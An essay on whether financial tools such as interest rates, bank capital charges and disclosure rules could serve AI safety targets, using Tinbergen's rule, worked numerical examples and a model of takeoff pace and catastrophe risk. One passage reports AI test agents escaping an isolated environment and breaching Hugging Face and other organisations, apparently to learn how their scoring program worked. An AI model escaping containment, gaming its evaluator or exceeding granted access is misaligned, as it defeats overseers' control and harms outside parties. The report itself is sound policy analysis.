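# Tinbergen's Rule and the Use of Financial Policy for AI Safety

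## Financial policy, frontier AI and the question between them

Governments use financial policy to keep prices steady, banks sound and investors informed. By 2026, building artificial intelligence had become so expensive that the firms doing it turned to lenders and stock markets on a very large scale. This raises the question of whether financial authorities could also use their tools to hold back dangerous AI, and what the economy would lose if they tried.

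The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who became the first director of his country's Central Planning Bureau in 1945, developed an economic principle for cases like this in the early 1950s. Almost no published work applies it to AI, so an answer has to come from the theory and from how firms pay for AI.

### Instruments, targets and three financial tools

An instrument is a variable that a policymaker sets directly, such as an interest rate. A target is a variable that the policymaker can only influence but tries to bring to a chosen value, as when a central bank uses the interest rate to aim for 2 percent inflation. Tinbergen's rule is that policy needs at least as many independent instruments as independent fixed targets to reach them all.

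A shower illustrates the idea. With one handle for hot water and one for cold, the bather can choose both the temperature and the force of the water. If the handles were welded together, the bather could still choose either one, but that choice would determine the other. The instruments must also be independent, meaning that they affect the targets in different proportions. Two handles that both ran lukewarm water would be no better than one.

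The best known of the three tools is the policy interest rate, the very short-term rate that a central bank sets or steers, usually for overnight money. The US Federal Reserve picks a range for the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When the policy rate goes up, banks charge more for loans, households and firms tend to borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Central banks normally use the rate to target inflation, and the Federal Reserve also has a duty to support employment. One rate applies to the whole economy, with no separate rate for buyers of AI chips. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* argues that monetary policy acts on the overall price level and cannot durably change the price of one thing relative to another.

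A bank funds its loans mostly with other people's money, chiefly deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which bankers call capital. When loans go bad, the shareholders lose first, so more capital gives depositors more protection. A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that capital must fund. The risk weight is a percentage that reflects how risky a type of asset is. Under a 10 percent requirement, a $100 million company loan with a risk weight of 100 percent ties up $10 million of capital. Mortgages of the same total value with a weight of 35 percent tie up $3.5 million, and government bonds with a weight of zero tie up nothing. A supervisor can therefore make one kind of lending more expensive than another, which a central bank cannot do with its policy rate.

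In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, a central banker says that regulation exists to sustain confidence in the value of deposits, the main stock of money that people hold. The speaker adds that regulators could get the same result by making banks hold only risk-free assets, but that this would be impractical and would not help the economy. The speech discusses bank capital and frontier AI as separate current issues.

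Disclosure rules differ from the other instruments because the regulator sets a list of matters to report, whereas a central bank or supervisor sets a number. These securities rules make firms publish the information investors need: audited accounts, the main risks to the business, and events that would lead a sensible investor to buy or sell. The aim is for share and bond prices to reflect the facts. A company may take enormous risks as long as it tells investors about them, and a company that raises money privately from large investors usually has to publish much less.

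### Frontier AI and capability risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers make them. Training, studying and running these models takes a great deal of computing capacity, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres and the electricity to power them.

Capability risk is the danger that an AI model's abilities lead to severe harm through misuse or loss of human control. Misuse would include a criminal using a model to help attack a hospital network. Loss of control would include a model pursuing its own goal through systems its developers never meant it to access.

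An example of the latter came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A commentator in the Daily Mail took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that a rogue model could get into any high street bank. According to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*, Andrew Bailey, the governor, rejected the criticism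 of the Bank's own defences but agreed that the matter was serious.

These incidents fell well short of catastrophe, but they make the risk concrete. They also matter for the choice of policy tools, because their immediate causes were weak containment and faulty test set-ups, which higher borrowing costs would affect only very indirectly.

Under Tinbergen's rule, capability risk and the financial risk of the AI boom are also separate targets, though they are easy to confuse. A bank can lose money on data-centre loans even if the models inside are harmless, and a company with perfect credit can release a dangerous model. The two risks overlap in cyber attacks. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports a July warning from the Bank of England that frontier models are increasingly able to exploit software vulnerabilities and could make attacks on banks and market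 infrastructure more sophisticated.

### Who pays for the build-out

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) proposes that finance enables infrastructure and infrastructure conditions capability, which is the reason to think financial tools could matter at all. Herrera offers this as a conceptual scheme and says he has not tested it, but it is plausible enough as a starting point. How much a financial authority can influence infrastructure through finance depends on where the money comes from.

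Until recently, the money for AI came mostly from the profits of a few very large companies. Capital spending, or capex, is what a firm pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) estimates that the four biggest spenders, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, will spend more than $720 billion on capex in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Some of this goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for the surge.

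That spending now exceeds the cash coming in. With Oracle added to the four, the companies had $542.9 billion of operating cash flow and $556.9 billion of capex in the first nine months of 2026 (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). It was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. They cut share buybacks by 83 percent, and the $50.6 billion they still paid out to shareholders came in effect from reserves, borrowing or new shares.

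The companies are in quite different financial positions. The table combines the spending plans collected in Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) with third-quarter cash flows from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The fund-raising figures come from Murugaboopathy and from Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026). Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex.

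| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Recent outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | −$33.5bn | $48.1bn of long-term debt |
| Alphabet | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn | $29bn of debt, about $12.4bn of shares |
| Meta | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn | Plan to sell up to $97.5bn of shares |
| Microsoft | $170bn | +$18.6bn | $25bn of bonds |

Lenders already demand different returns from these firms. Microsoft's longest new bond, due in 2066, pays 1.05 percentage points more than US government debt, while a 40-year Alphabet bond was trading at about 1.33 points above it, according to Globes. That margin is part of a firm's cost of capital, the return it must pay lenders and shareholders for their money.

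Bonds are the largest visible source of borrowed money. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), puts bond sales by AI firms at $243 billion in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from less than 4 percent to about 8 percent over the same period. The Bank of England puts AI debt for 2026 at about $450 billion by the start of October, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026). The two counts may cover different firms or kinds of debt, so the near doubling from 2025 to 2026 is only a rough guide.

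Aldasoro and colleagues find that private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) to AI-related firms grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion outstanding in 2025. Oracle relies on debt more than most. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its 2026 financial year, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData reported in IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026).

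Bank loans and leases are harder to measure. A separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, can borrow money to build a data centre and then rent it to a technology company. The borrowing may then stay off the technology company's balance sheet, though the rent is just as binding. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) lists off-balance-sheet deals, along with record bonds and new shares, among the ways that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon now fund AI. Aldasoro and colleagues give no total for bank loans or leases. Banks also lend to the private credit funds, so their exposure to AI is larger than their direct loans. In *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, the finance professor João Gomes (2026) says he thinks the Federal Reserve itself lacks a clear picture, and he asks it to find out where the debts and the eventual losses would sit. He cites a Morgan Stanley projection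 of nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment through 2028, about half of which would have to come from outside the firms.

Google and Meta build frontier models and can pay for much of the work out of advertising revenue. The specialist developers OpenAI and Anthropic have no such older business. They have relied on customers' payments and on selling shares to private investors, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so other companies often issue the bonds that pay for their data centres, and a rise in interest rates affects them partly by making compute more expensive. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, falls between the two groups. It sold shares to the public in June, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and has provisionally budgeted $278 billion for 2027 to expand its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, Finance.ua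 reports.

The turn to outside money gives financial policy a way to influence AI investment that it lacked when profits covered everything, though how much influence is doubtful. *How The AI Boom Is Challenging Central Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, raises the possibility that high expected returns and internal funds would let the big AI investors keep spending through a rise in interest rates, so that the slowdown fell on other businesses and households. That would hurt them and do very little for AI safety.

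### What financial authorities have proposed

No central bank appears to have proposed using interest rates or capital requirements to reduce capability risk. The world has many bank supervisors and securities regulators, though, and one of them may have suggested it without attracting much notice.

Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) attributes the view in its title to Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank (ECB), though the risks she named were to financial stability. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, seems to rule out restraining AI. "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations," she said in a June speech reported by The Next Web (2026), and she urged Europe to prepare instead. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England took a similar line that month in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), which proposes resilience and cooperation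 between countries as remedies.

Bailey has been more specific, and his remedies target the models themselves. He wants rigorous testing before and after release, and "credible points of intervention" based on lessons from incidents and near misses, according to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026). He said formal regulation may follow in time, but he would not start with it. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that he also called for a way to shut systems down. In a November speech in Zurich, he added a call for better incident reporting and separately raised the possibility of an AI asset bubble, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*.

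Mandates explain part of this. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the financial system as a whole, exists to remove or reduce systemic risks to that system's resilience, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). An AI-assisted attack on banks falls within that remit. Even for this kind of attack, the European Central Bank's response, as The Next Web describes it, was to tell banks to tighten their own cybersecurity, not to act on AI developers.

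Economists who write about AI for central banks mostly address other problems. Aldasoro and colleagues' section on central banks covers inflation that is hard to interpret and the damage from a fall in asset prices, but not capability risk. Gomes comes closest to Tinbergen when he writes that the task is "to match instruments to problems". The problems he means are inflation and hidden financial fragility, and he warns that a rate rise aimed at the wrong one could expose debts nobody understands while making productive investment more expensive. He also thinks central bankers "have no business choosing which AI projects deserve funding". An authority that used financial tools against capability risk would come close to making such choices, unless it was willing to slow every project equally.

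## How Tinbergen's rule works

Economists usually put the interest rate and tax rates into a model of the economy and work out what inflation and employment will be. A government that has already decided what inflation and employment it wants has the reverse problem. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, used the same equations for this problem, but took the targets (inflation and employment) as known and solved for the instruments (the interest rate and tax rates).

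Tinbergen's rule comes from counting equations and unknowns. A model with ten independent equations can normally determine ten unknowns. In a forecast, these might be inflation, employment and eight variables that nobody is targeting, such as imports and wages. Once the government fixes target values for inflation and employment, only eight unknowns remain, and the ten equations will usually contradict one another. If the government can freely set two instruments, their values become unknowns too, which brings the total back to ten. A third target would require a third instrument.

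Tinbergen had already built the first statistical model of a whole economy, and Morgan (2019), in *Recovering Tinbergen*, argues that his theory of policy follows the same logic. The theory caught on quickly. The Dutch economist Henri Theil wrote that it was hard to find an earlier systematic analysis as clear and simple (Theil, 1956, *On the Theory of Economic Policy*). Tinbergen's 1956 book on the design of economic policy applied the method to many worked problems. *The Old Theory of Economic Policy and the New Institutionalism* likens the book's approach to systems analysis in engineering.

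### Existence and independence

For small changes, economists can reduce a model to its targets and instruments and write it as y = Bx. Here y is the list of changes the government wants in its targets, and x is the list of changes in its instruments. B is a table of effects, or matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each instrument. With two targets and two instruments, it stands for two equations:

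y₁ = b₁₁x₁ + b₁₂x₂

y₂ = b₂₁x₁ + b₂₂x₂

The number b₁₂ is the change in target 1 from one unit of instrument 2, and the other b's work the same way. Solving for the instruments gives:

x₁ = (b₂₂y₁ − b₁₂y₂) / D

x₂ = (b₁₁y₂ − b₂₁y₁) / D

where D = b₁₁b₂₂ − b₁₂b₂₁.

The formula fails when D is zero, because it would require dividing by zero. With two working instruments, this happens when one instrument's effects are a fixed multiple of the other's, so the two are not independent. The rank of B is its number of independent columns. If the rank equals the number of targets, policy can reach every combination of target values; otherwise it can reach only some. Having as many instruments as targets is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) explain in *The theory of economic policy*.

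With fewer independent instruments than targets, a policymaker can hit all the targets only if the target values happen to be compatible. With more independent instruments than targets, there are infinitely many solutions. The policymaker can set the spare instruments to any values and solve for the others, or pick the combination that does the least damage elsewhere.

The Canadian economist Robert Mundell gave an example of instruments that look independent but may not be in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962). He considered a country with a fixed exchange rate that wanted full employment without inflation and balanced international payments. It could change its interest rate or its budget surplus. Raising either one reduces spending at home, and so reduces imports. If investors cannot move money across borders, neither instrument has any other effect, so both affect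 the two targets in the same ratio. If money can move even a little, a higher interest rate also attracts foreign funds. The instruments then become independent, because the higher rate improves the balance of payments by more than the fall in spending alone would.

The same problem can arise when one target depends on another. HET Website's *The Burden of the Debt and Functional Finance* describes a "common funnel", in which government spending and the money supply both affect inflation only through total demand. A government cannot then set output with one and inflation with the other, because inflation follows from output whichever one it uses.

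Interest rates and bank capital requirements both affect AI developers by raising the cost of capital, so they may not be independent instruments. A capital requirement that singled out loans to AI firms would be independent of the interest rate to the extent that it raised those firms' costs relative to other firms'.

### Inflation and a delay to AI

Suppose a government wants to lower inflation by 1 percentage point and delay frontier AI by 12 months. It controls an interest rate and may be able to add one of two other instruments. One is a capital charge, which raises the capital requirement on bank loans to AI firms. The other is a direct AI rule, which governs the development or release of AI itself and in this example limits development. The numbers below are invented, and the real effect of interest rates on AI may be very different.

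| One unit of | Lowers inflation by | Delays frontier AI by |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate (1 percentage point) | 0.5 points | 1 month |
| Capital charge | 0.1 points | 0.5 months |
| Direct limit on AI | 0 | 4 months |

If the central bank uses only the interest rate, a rise of 2 points meets the inflation target but delays AI by only 2 months. To get the full 12 months, it would have to raise the rate by 12 points, which would lower inflation by 6 points. If prices had been rising by 3 percent a year, they would start falling by 3 percent a year. In this example, any rise in the rate delays AI by 2 months for each point it takes off inflation, but the government wanted a 12-month delay with inflation only 1 point lower.

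Adding the capital charge gives two equations in two unknowns, with r for the rise in the interest rate and k for units of the charge:

0.5r + 0.1k = 1

r + 0.5k = 12

D is 0.15, so a solution exists, with k = 33.3 and r = −4.7. The government needs a charge of about 33 units and an interest rate cut of 4.7 points, even though it wants inflation to fall.

The central bank cuts the interest rate because 33 units of the charge would lower inflation by 3.3 points on their own, and it has to bring inflation back up by 2.3 points. The lower rate speeds AI up by 4.7 months, which the charge also has to offset. The size of this charge depends on how big a unit is. If a unit were one percentage point on the capital requirement, the charge would raise a bank's requirement on these loans from 10 percent to 43 percent.

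The solution is also sensitive to errors in the assumed effects. If each unit of the charge lowered inflation by 0.15 points instead of the assumed 0.1, the same settings would lower inflation by 2.7 points instead of 1. It is easy to misjudge the charge's effect by that much because nobody has tried the policy.

The central bank also cannot always cut the interest rate far enough. If the rate starts at 4 percent and cannot go below zero, it can fall by at most 4 points. The government then has only one free instrument again and must miss one of its targets. It can use 30 units of the charge, which meets the inflation target but delays AI by only 11 months. Or it can use 32 units, which gives the full 12 months but lowers inflation by 1.2 points.

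With the direct limit in place of the capital charge, the equations become:

0.5r = 1

r + 4d = 12

where d is the number of units of the limit. The central bank raises the rate by 2 points, which delays AI by 2 months, and 2.5 units of the limit supply the other ten.

Here the central bank can set its rate without knowing anything about AI, because the limit has no effect on inflation. The AI regulator needs to know what the central bank has done, or at least see the resulting 2 months of delay. With the capital charge, however, the supervisor and the central bank would each have to allow for what the other was doing.

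### Pairing instruments with targets

In practice, separate authorities often control separate instruments, and each tends to adjust its own instrument toward its own target without solving the equations together. Mundell pointed out that a government can use Tinbergen's rule to determine whether a solution exists and where it lies, but the rule does not guarantee that any particular way of adjusting policy will lead there. He added the principle of effective market classification, under which each instrument should go to the target on which it has the most influence relative to the others. *On the Origins of the Fleming-Mundell Model* (Boughton, 2003) traces this principle to a 1960 article.

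The assignment depends on the tools' relative effects. In the example, raising the interest rate by one point delays AI by a month, twice as long as adding one unit of the capital charge does. But for each month of delay, the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points, and the charge lowers it by only 0.2. The interest rate should therefore be used for inflation and the charge for AI, even though the interest rate looks like the stronger tool for both.

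The table shows what happens if two authorities take turns adjusting their instruments, starting from no change in either. In each round, one authority moves the interest rate until it hits its target exactly, and then the other does the same with the charge.

| Round | Rate aimed at inflation, charge at AI | Rate aimed at AI, charge at inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rate +2, charge 20 | rate +12, charge −50 |
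| 2 | rate −2, charge 28 | rate +37, charge −175 |
| 3 | rate −3.6, charge 31.2 | rate +99.5, charge −487.5 |

The settings converge to the solution of −4.7 and 33.3 with Mundell's pairing, but diverge to absurd values with the opposite one. In the opposite pairing, each authority's correction pushes the other's target off by more than the other can fix without making things worse again.

Mundell's own example was a country with full employment and a balance-of-payments deficit. If the government raises its budget surplus to close the deficit, unemployment threatens to rise, so the central bank cuts the interest rate. Money then leaves the country, and the payments deficit comes back larger than before. If the central bank instead raises the interest rate to close the deficit, and the government runs a smaller surplus to protect jobs, the problem shrinks with each round. Mundell noted that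 this result does not depend on the authorities taking turns.

His assignment holds when the exchange rate is fixed and money moves across borders. Boughton reports that the exchange-rate system determines whether monetary policy should be assigned to the domestic or the foreign target. The right pairing therefore depends on the numbers in B, and nobody has good estimates of them for AI.

### One instrument for two goals

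A government that lacks a second instrument still has to set the one it has. Tinbergen's fixed targets give it little help, because they treat a small miss the same as a large one. Theil replaced them with a loss function, a formula that measures how bad each miss is, and had the policymaker minimize the total. According to Acocella and colleagues, this gives the policy problem a solution even when there are fewer instruments than targets. They add that the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had come close to the idea earlier and had proposed interviewing policymakers to find out what they wanted.

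Suppose the government has only the interest rate, and considers missing the inflation target by one point as bad as missing the AI target by six months. If the loss grows with the square of each miss, it is:

L = 36(0.5r − 1)² + (r − 12)²

The weight is 36, the square of six. The loss is smallest at r = 3, where inflation falls by 1.5 points, half a point more than the target, and AI is delayed by 3 months, nine months less than the target.

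Increasing the rise from 2 points to 3 adds 9 to the loss from inflation and takes 19 off the loss from AI, so it is worth doing. Going from 3 to 4 would add 27 and take off only 17. With squared losses, a small step past the inflation target always reduces the total loss, because a tiny miss adds almost nothing. A government that cared more about inflation would stop sooner. If it considered a one-point miss on inflation as bad as a twelve-month miss on AI, the best rise would be about 2.3 points.

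The compromise at 3 points misses both targets. *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* finds something similar for central banks that follow a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate based on inflation and employment. With one instrument, a central bank can reach one goal, which can be a weighted combination of two targets. But in the paper's model, a central bank that adds employment to its rule generally misses both its inflation and employment targets.

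Theil also let the instruments count in the loss function, so a government can include its dislike of large swings in interest rates. The method cannot supply the weights, so somebody has to decide how many months of delay to AI are worth a point of inflation, and the policy depends on that decision.

### Several instruments for one target

The calculations so far treat the effects in B as known. When those effects are uncertain, a policymaker may have reason to use more instruments than targets. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the American economist William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure of the effects of policy will in general use every instrument available, even for a single target.

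Suppose the 12-month delay is the only target, leaving inflation aside for now. The direct limit delays AI by 4 months per unit on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 2 months. A blunt instrument is one whose effect on its intended target is small or uncertain relative to its effects on everything else. The one in this example delays AI by 1 month per unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1 month. The errors are independent, so an unlucky result with one tool doesn't make an unlucky result with the other any more or less likely.

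With d units of the direct tool and b units of the blunt one, the expected squared miss is:

(12 − 4d − b)² + 4d² + b²

The first term is the shortfall that the policymaker plans for. The other two are the variance, the unplanned part, and they grow with the square of each tool's setting because a bigger dose of an uncertain medicine has a more uncertain effect. Setting the derivative with respect to each tool to zero gives:

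12 − 4d − b = d

12 − 4d − b = b

So d and b are equal, and 12 = 6d. The best policy is therefore 2 units of each tool, for an intended total of 8 + 2 = 10 months. This deliberately falls two months short because the risk from using more of the tools outweighs the gain.

| Tools in use | Setting | Delay aimed at | Expected squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 months | 144 |
| Blunt tool alone | 6 units | 6 months | 72 |
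| Direct tool alone | 2.4 units | 9.6 months | 28.8 |
| Both | 2 units each | 10 months | 24 |

The blunt tool helps because independent errors partly cancel, which is also why investors hold more than one share. But most of the gain comes from the direct tool, and adding the blunt one reduces the expected miss by only a sixth.

In *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, Williams (2013) shows that a central bank with one instrument should be cautious for the same reason. If the instrument's average effect equals its standard deviation, the bank should respond half as strongly as it would under certainty. If the average is twice the standard deviation, it should respond 80 percent as strongly. The table shows the same ratios, since under certainty the bank would need 12 units of the blunt tool alone or 3 of the direct tool alone.

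Central bankers still take Brainard's argument seriously. A speech published by the Federal Reserve (2024) cited it as a reason to respond more cautiously to shocks. Williams stresses that caution is different from inaction. In his estimated model of the weak US economy of 2013, the best policy still responded strongly, though less strongly than if the central bank had been certain of the policy's effects. His calculation leaves out learning, and some economists argue for bolder moves under uncertainty.

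The argument for using both tools applies only when the uncertainty is about what the tools do. If the uncertainty is about outside events, such as an unexpected breakthrough that would speed up AI whatever the government did, the best plan on average is the same as it would be with no uncertainty, and an extra tool is redundant.

It also depends on the errors being independent. Williams studied a central bank that could lower its short-term rate or buy bonds. He assumed that both worked through the same channel, with additional uncertainty about the bond purchases. Under these assumptions, the bank should buy bonds only after the short-term rate reaches zero. In the AI example, the two tools' errors might be correlated because developers could escape both by moving abroad. If the correlation reached 0.5, the best policy would drop the blunt tool.

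A government would gain little from combining interest rates with capital requirements. Both work by raising the cost of capital, so its uncertainty about how AI firms respond to that cost would affect both. Combining either with a direct limit has a better chance of spreading the risk.

Brainard's calculation, as set out here, also ignores side effects, which are the main objection to a blunt tool. Suppose inflation is already where the government wants it, and each unit of the blunt tool lowers it by 0.5 points. With the earlier weight of 36, the best setting of the blunt tool falls from 2 units to about 0.24, and the total expected loss is 28.2, compared with 28.8 for the direct tool alone. The blunt tool still reduces the loss, but hardly by enough to justify the work of organising it.

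A policy's effects can also change because people expect it. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of Tinbergen's approach in 1976, and Acocella and colleagues describe how much influence the approach lost as a result. An AI developer that expected a capital charge could borrow heavily before it took effect, so the charge would cause a shorter delay than past lending data suggested. Acocella and colleagues think the private sector can rarely fully offset a policy, and would not usually try. They are more worried about conflict between players who each have enough instruments to reach their own targets. If a safety regulator wanted a 12-month delay, an industry ministry wanted none, and each had the means to get its way, no equilibrium would exist.

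### What the rule does not forbid

Tinbergen's rule allows a government to use one instrument for more than one purpose. In the example, a central bank that raises its rate by 2 points to control inflation also delays AI by 2 months, with no further increase. If the government wanted a 2-month delay, one instrument would meet both targets. But with one instrument, it cannot choose the two targets independently.

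A government with enough independent instruments may still not want to use them, as the 43 percent capital requirement suggests. A government with too few has to decide how far it will let inflation move from its target for each extra month of delay, a kind of compromise that economists study under the theory of second best. The rule also takes the targets as given, so a government cannot use it to judge whether delaying frontier AI by 12 months would make it any safer.

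## What AI safety policy is trying to control

The 12-month delay in the earlier example would make frontier AI safer only if someone used the time well. Delay is also just one of several things a government might want from AI safety policy, and a higher cost of capital affects some of them much more than others.

### Four targets

The pace of capability is how soon developers build models with a given level of ability. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, reach a specified level. The group wants pacing mainly to reduce existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

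The safety share is the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to making its models safer. Safety work includes getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, studying what happens inside them, and testing them. Two developers could finish equally capable models on the same day after using very different amounts of compute for safety work.

Security means protecting a model from theft, and containment means keeping it inside the systems where it belongs. Thieves would want the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop theft by determined states. The July attack on Hugging Face was a failure of containment.

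Release conditions determine who may use a model, after what tests and with what safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists pre-approvals and release gates as separate steps, so a government could control a model's release without controlling its development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate a model before its release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

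For each target, the table gives a failure it is meant to prevent and the likely effect of a higher cost of capital. The effects in the last column are judgments based on how developers spend money, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| Target | Example of failure | Likely effect of dearer capital |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability | Models become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them | Slower, because developers can afford less compute |
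| Safety share | A developer trains a strong model and barely studies its behaviour | Could go either way |
| Security and containment | A foreign state steals a model's weights | Little, unless developers cut security budgets |
| Release conditions | A criminal uses a newly released model to attack a hospital | Little, though a need for revenue could hasten releases |

A government with fixed goals for all four would need at least four independent instruments. It might be able to make some progress without slowing development. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies would reduce risk with little effect on innovation.

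### Money and the division of compute

A developer raises money, buys or rents compute with it, and then decides what to run. A lender charges the same rate whether the chips train a stronger model, test an existing one for dangerous behaviour or answer customers' questions. A higher cost of capital therefore makes every use more expensive by the same proportion. The developer can afford less compute in total, but has no direct reason to change how it divides that compute among these uses.

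Developers can also move compute easily between uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), quotes Anthropic's registration statement with the US securities regulator, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic directs it among research, model development, customers and internal use. According to figures Gan collected, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

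Finance clearly affects total compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes the rapid growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their revenue and funding. But Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, so more expensive financing would mainly affect later purchases.

A shortage of money might change the division indirectly. The developer might favour paying customers over research, and might cut safety research first because it brings in little revenue. Or it might protect safety research because cutting it would save little. There seem to be no published estimates of which is more likely.

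### A model of pace and danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the pace of frontier AI and safety research together affect the probability of catastrophe. Gan uses "catastrophe" to mean a disastrous failure or loss of control over AI, so the model covers only part of capability risk.

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when an AI can do all the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Total compute, K, doubles every six months. At full speed, a developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.

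Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where x is the share of compute in capability research, so xK is the amount. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models help to build their successors. At full speed the whole period takes 18 months, and the second half of the rise in capability takes only the last three.

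The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where λ is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, per month. The term h(F) is the danger per month of having a model at level F, which could escape control at any time. The term k(F) is the danger per step upward, which arises because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. It depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes.

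S is safety knowledge, which grows over time and reduces both dangers. A year of learning at the full-speed rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

Gan describes his numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. He takes the 18 months and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the probability falls to 40 percent under strict safety regulation. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the period and uses it to set how fast safety knowledge grows. The model therefore assumes that more time greatly improves safety, so its results cannot be evidence for that claim.

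### What halving compute does to the date

Reaching the end of the period takes a fixed amount of research, so a slower developer has to continue until it has done as much as the full-speed one. With Gan's numbers, the length of the period in months, T, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

where x₀ is the full-speed research share and x is the new one. If the developer halves its research compute, x₀/x is 2. The bracket equals 1.83, multiplying it by √2 gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Since 3.59 is 2 to the power of 22.1/12, the period lasts 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months.

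The delay is short partly because half the compute still gives 71 percent of the speed. Compute also keeps growing, so the slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches each later level. Gan calculates that the delay would be 7.5 months without that growth.

Halving a developer's total compute, K, delays it as much as halving the share it uses for research, x, because the two enter the capability equation only as the product xK. A developer with a 50 percent research share has as much research compute as one with twice as many chips and a 25 percent share. Higher financing costs would affect capability through K.

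| Cut in research compute | Length of period | Delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0 | 75% |
| 10% | 18.6 months | 0.6 months | 74% |
| 25% | 19.7 months | 1.7 months | 71% |
| 50% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months | 66% |
| 85% | 30 months | 12 months | 47% |

Gan gives the results for no cut, a 50 percent cut and a cut of about 85 percent, and the other two rows follow from his equations. The 12-month delay the government wanted in the earlier example would require developers to give up about 85 percent of their research compute.

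More expensive financing is more likely to slow purchases of new chips than to remove chips developers already have. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the same equations give a period of 22.5 months. A lasting slowdown of that size would therefore cause about the same delay as losing half the chips at the start.

### From months to probability

Gan measures the benefit of delay with what he calls the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. Cumulative hazard, H, is the danger added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

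At full speed the value of a month is 8.3 percent, which means that a month of delay takes 0.083 off H, not 8.3 percentage points off the probability. A delay of 4.1 months therefore lowers H by about 0.34, to 1.05, which gives a probability of about 65 percent.

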